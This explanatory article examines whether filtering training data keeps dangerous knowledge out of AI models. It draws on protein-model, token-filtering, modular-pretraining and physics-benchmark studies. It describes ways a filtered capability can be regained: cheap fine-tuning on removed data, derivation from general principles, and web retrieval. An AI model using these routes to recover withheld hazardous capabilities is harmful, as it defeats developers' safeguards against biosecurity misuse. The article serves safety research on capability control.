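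| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered model got almost the full benefit of its larger size on non-viral proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and some other families showed almost none. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost ability with less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant data are public.

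Another of their tests comes closest to measuring whether a model can work out what was left out. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins still rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. General lessons about how mutations affect proteins evidently apply to viral proteins too. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same data and stayed 0.091 ahead.

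The experiment partly supports the Biosecurity Data Levels. When the researchers removed only some virus families, the models lost ability mainly on those families, as the proposal assumes. But that ability costs little to restore, so the levels would have to control access to the data as well as what developers leave out, and they could control access only to new data.

### What happens in larger models

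So far, filtering has reduced the performance of larger models more than that of smaller ones, when each is compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. This is surprising because a larger model might be expected to need fewer hints.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using it as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents because a model can learn a surprising amount from a short passage, as when GPT-2, an earlier model, picked up some basic French from quotations in English documents. The largest filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but kept its scores in biology and other subjects. An unfiltered model could match its grasp of medical text with about 1/7,000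 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 when the researchers removed whole documents instead.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They offer a plausible explanation. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other texts. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its progress depends on learning the subject itself.

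They also built a model with removable parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. With a part switched off, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as if it had never trained on it. A developer could therefore offer several levels of access to one model, with the nuclear part available only to approved users. The method also worked better than filtering when the training data was imperfectly sorted. When only half the data had labels, the filtered models did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for the model with its removable parts switched off.

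These studies measure the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one, and that gap can widen while both improve. In the table of protein results, the filtered model got better at viral proteins as it grew, but more slowly. A developer who wants to keep an ability below a fixed level has to track the filtered model's score itself, because a large enough model may exceed that level despite the filter.

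The models in these comparisons are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the tests did not let them reason at length. Anthropic described its model only as medium-sized. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI has filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an openly released model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, complained that companies reveal very little about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

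### Physics answers nobody had published

The best evidence on stronger reasoning comes from a test unrelated to filtering. *TheoPhysEval* (Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose answers were unpublished. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and computing tools, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without the web it got 46 right, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

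Most of the problems adapt known work. For example, one is to redo a published five-dimensional calculation about a black hole-like object in four dimensions. To solve it, a physicist has to find the original paper, change the equations and write a program to solve the new ones. This took a co-author of the paper about a day.

Leaving these answers out of the training data did almost nothing to stop the models from giving them. If a missing detail follows from published equations by known steps, a strong model can probably work it out. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment could not, but they were much weaker, and their training data also left out the surrounding subject.

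However, the physics models could still use the methods of their field without web access. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues suggest that removing web access had little effect because the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The test therefore shows that a model can rebuild an answer from its field's methods, but not that it can rebuild the methods. *PHYRD* (2026) asks models to derive published physics results and then to extend others to changed conditions. It found that the remaining failures include missing arguments and problems of theoretical structure, as well as algebra mistakes.

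This is a problem for any level scheme. To keep a model from deriving a detail that was left out, a developer would also have to remove the methods for deriving it, which are the general principles the scheme is supposed to leave free. A model without nuclear physics may be unable to derive a weapons designer's figures, but it is also of little use to a reactor engineer. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

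A derived answer is also less useful to someone who can't check it. The physicists knew which of the 50 answers was wrong because they had the solutions. A user without the solutions would not know, but could accept a 2% error rate if mistakes were easy to discover.

### Facts that somebody has to observe

Reasoning alone cannot supply a fact that could just as easily have been different. A model can calculate how long a tank of known size takes to empty through a known pipe, but it cannot work out whether the tank is full today. This difference affects what information a developer can protect by leaving it out.

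| Missing fact | Can a model derive it? | Can a web search supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| How far a bridge of published dimensions sags under a given load | Yes, from engineering principles | It hardly needs to |
| How fast a new alloy corrodes in seawater | Only roughly, until someone measures it | Yes, if a laboratory has published the result |
| Which street valve supplies the hospital | No, because the builders could have chosen another | Yes, if the water department has published it |
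| Whether a named power station is running this morning | No | Yes, if the owner or the market operator reports it |

Filtering training data works best for facts like the one about the valve. They stay true for years, so a model could memorise them, and it could not work them out from theory. Filtering makes no difference for the power station, because training ended before this morning and the model could not have learned the answer. In that case, the developer has to control what the model can look up.

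The alloy falls in between. Predictions may improve until nobody needs the measurement, as partly happened when the protein model got better at viruses by training on other proteins. Developers should therefore retest such cases with each new model.

Facts that cannot be derived from theory can still leave traces from which a model could infer them. In Alchian's case, physics narrowed the fuel to four metals but could not show which one the government was buying. Share prices hinted at the answer. A model with only the same textbooks could have listed the four metals but would have had to guess among them. With the prices, it could have repeated Alchian's inference in seconds.

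A search tool restores such traces, along with any omitted fact that is public. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names online retrieval as a way for a model to regain a capability its developer kept out of training, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* did well once they could read the relevant summary. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could run the same search without the model, so the model adds little if the answer is on the first page of results. It adds more if the answer is in 40 technical reports the user would not understand. Harmless answers to separate requests can also combine into something harmful.

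Models' ability to use what they read can help protect facts that are not public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep hazardous knowledge out of its model and put it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can reach. An approved water engineer could then ask which valve supplies the hospital, while the same model could not answer a stranger. The arrangement would not protect the sag of the bridge, which the model could calculate for either of them.
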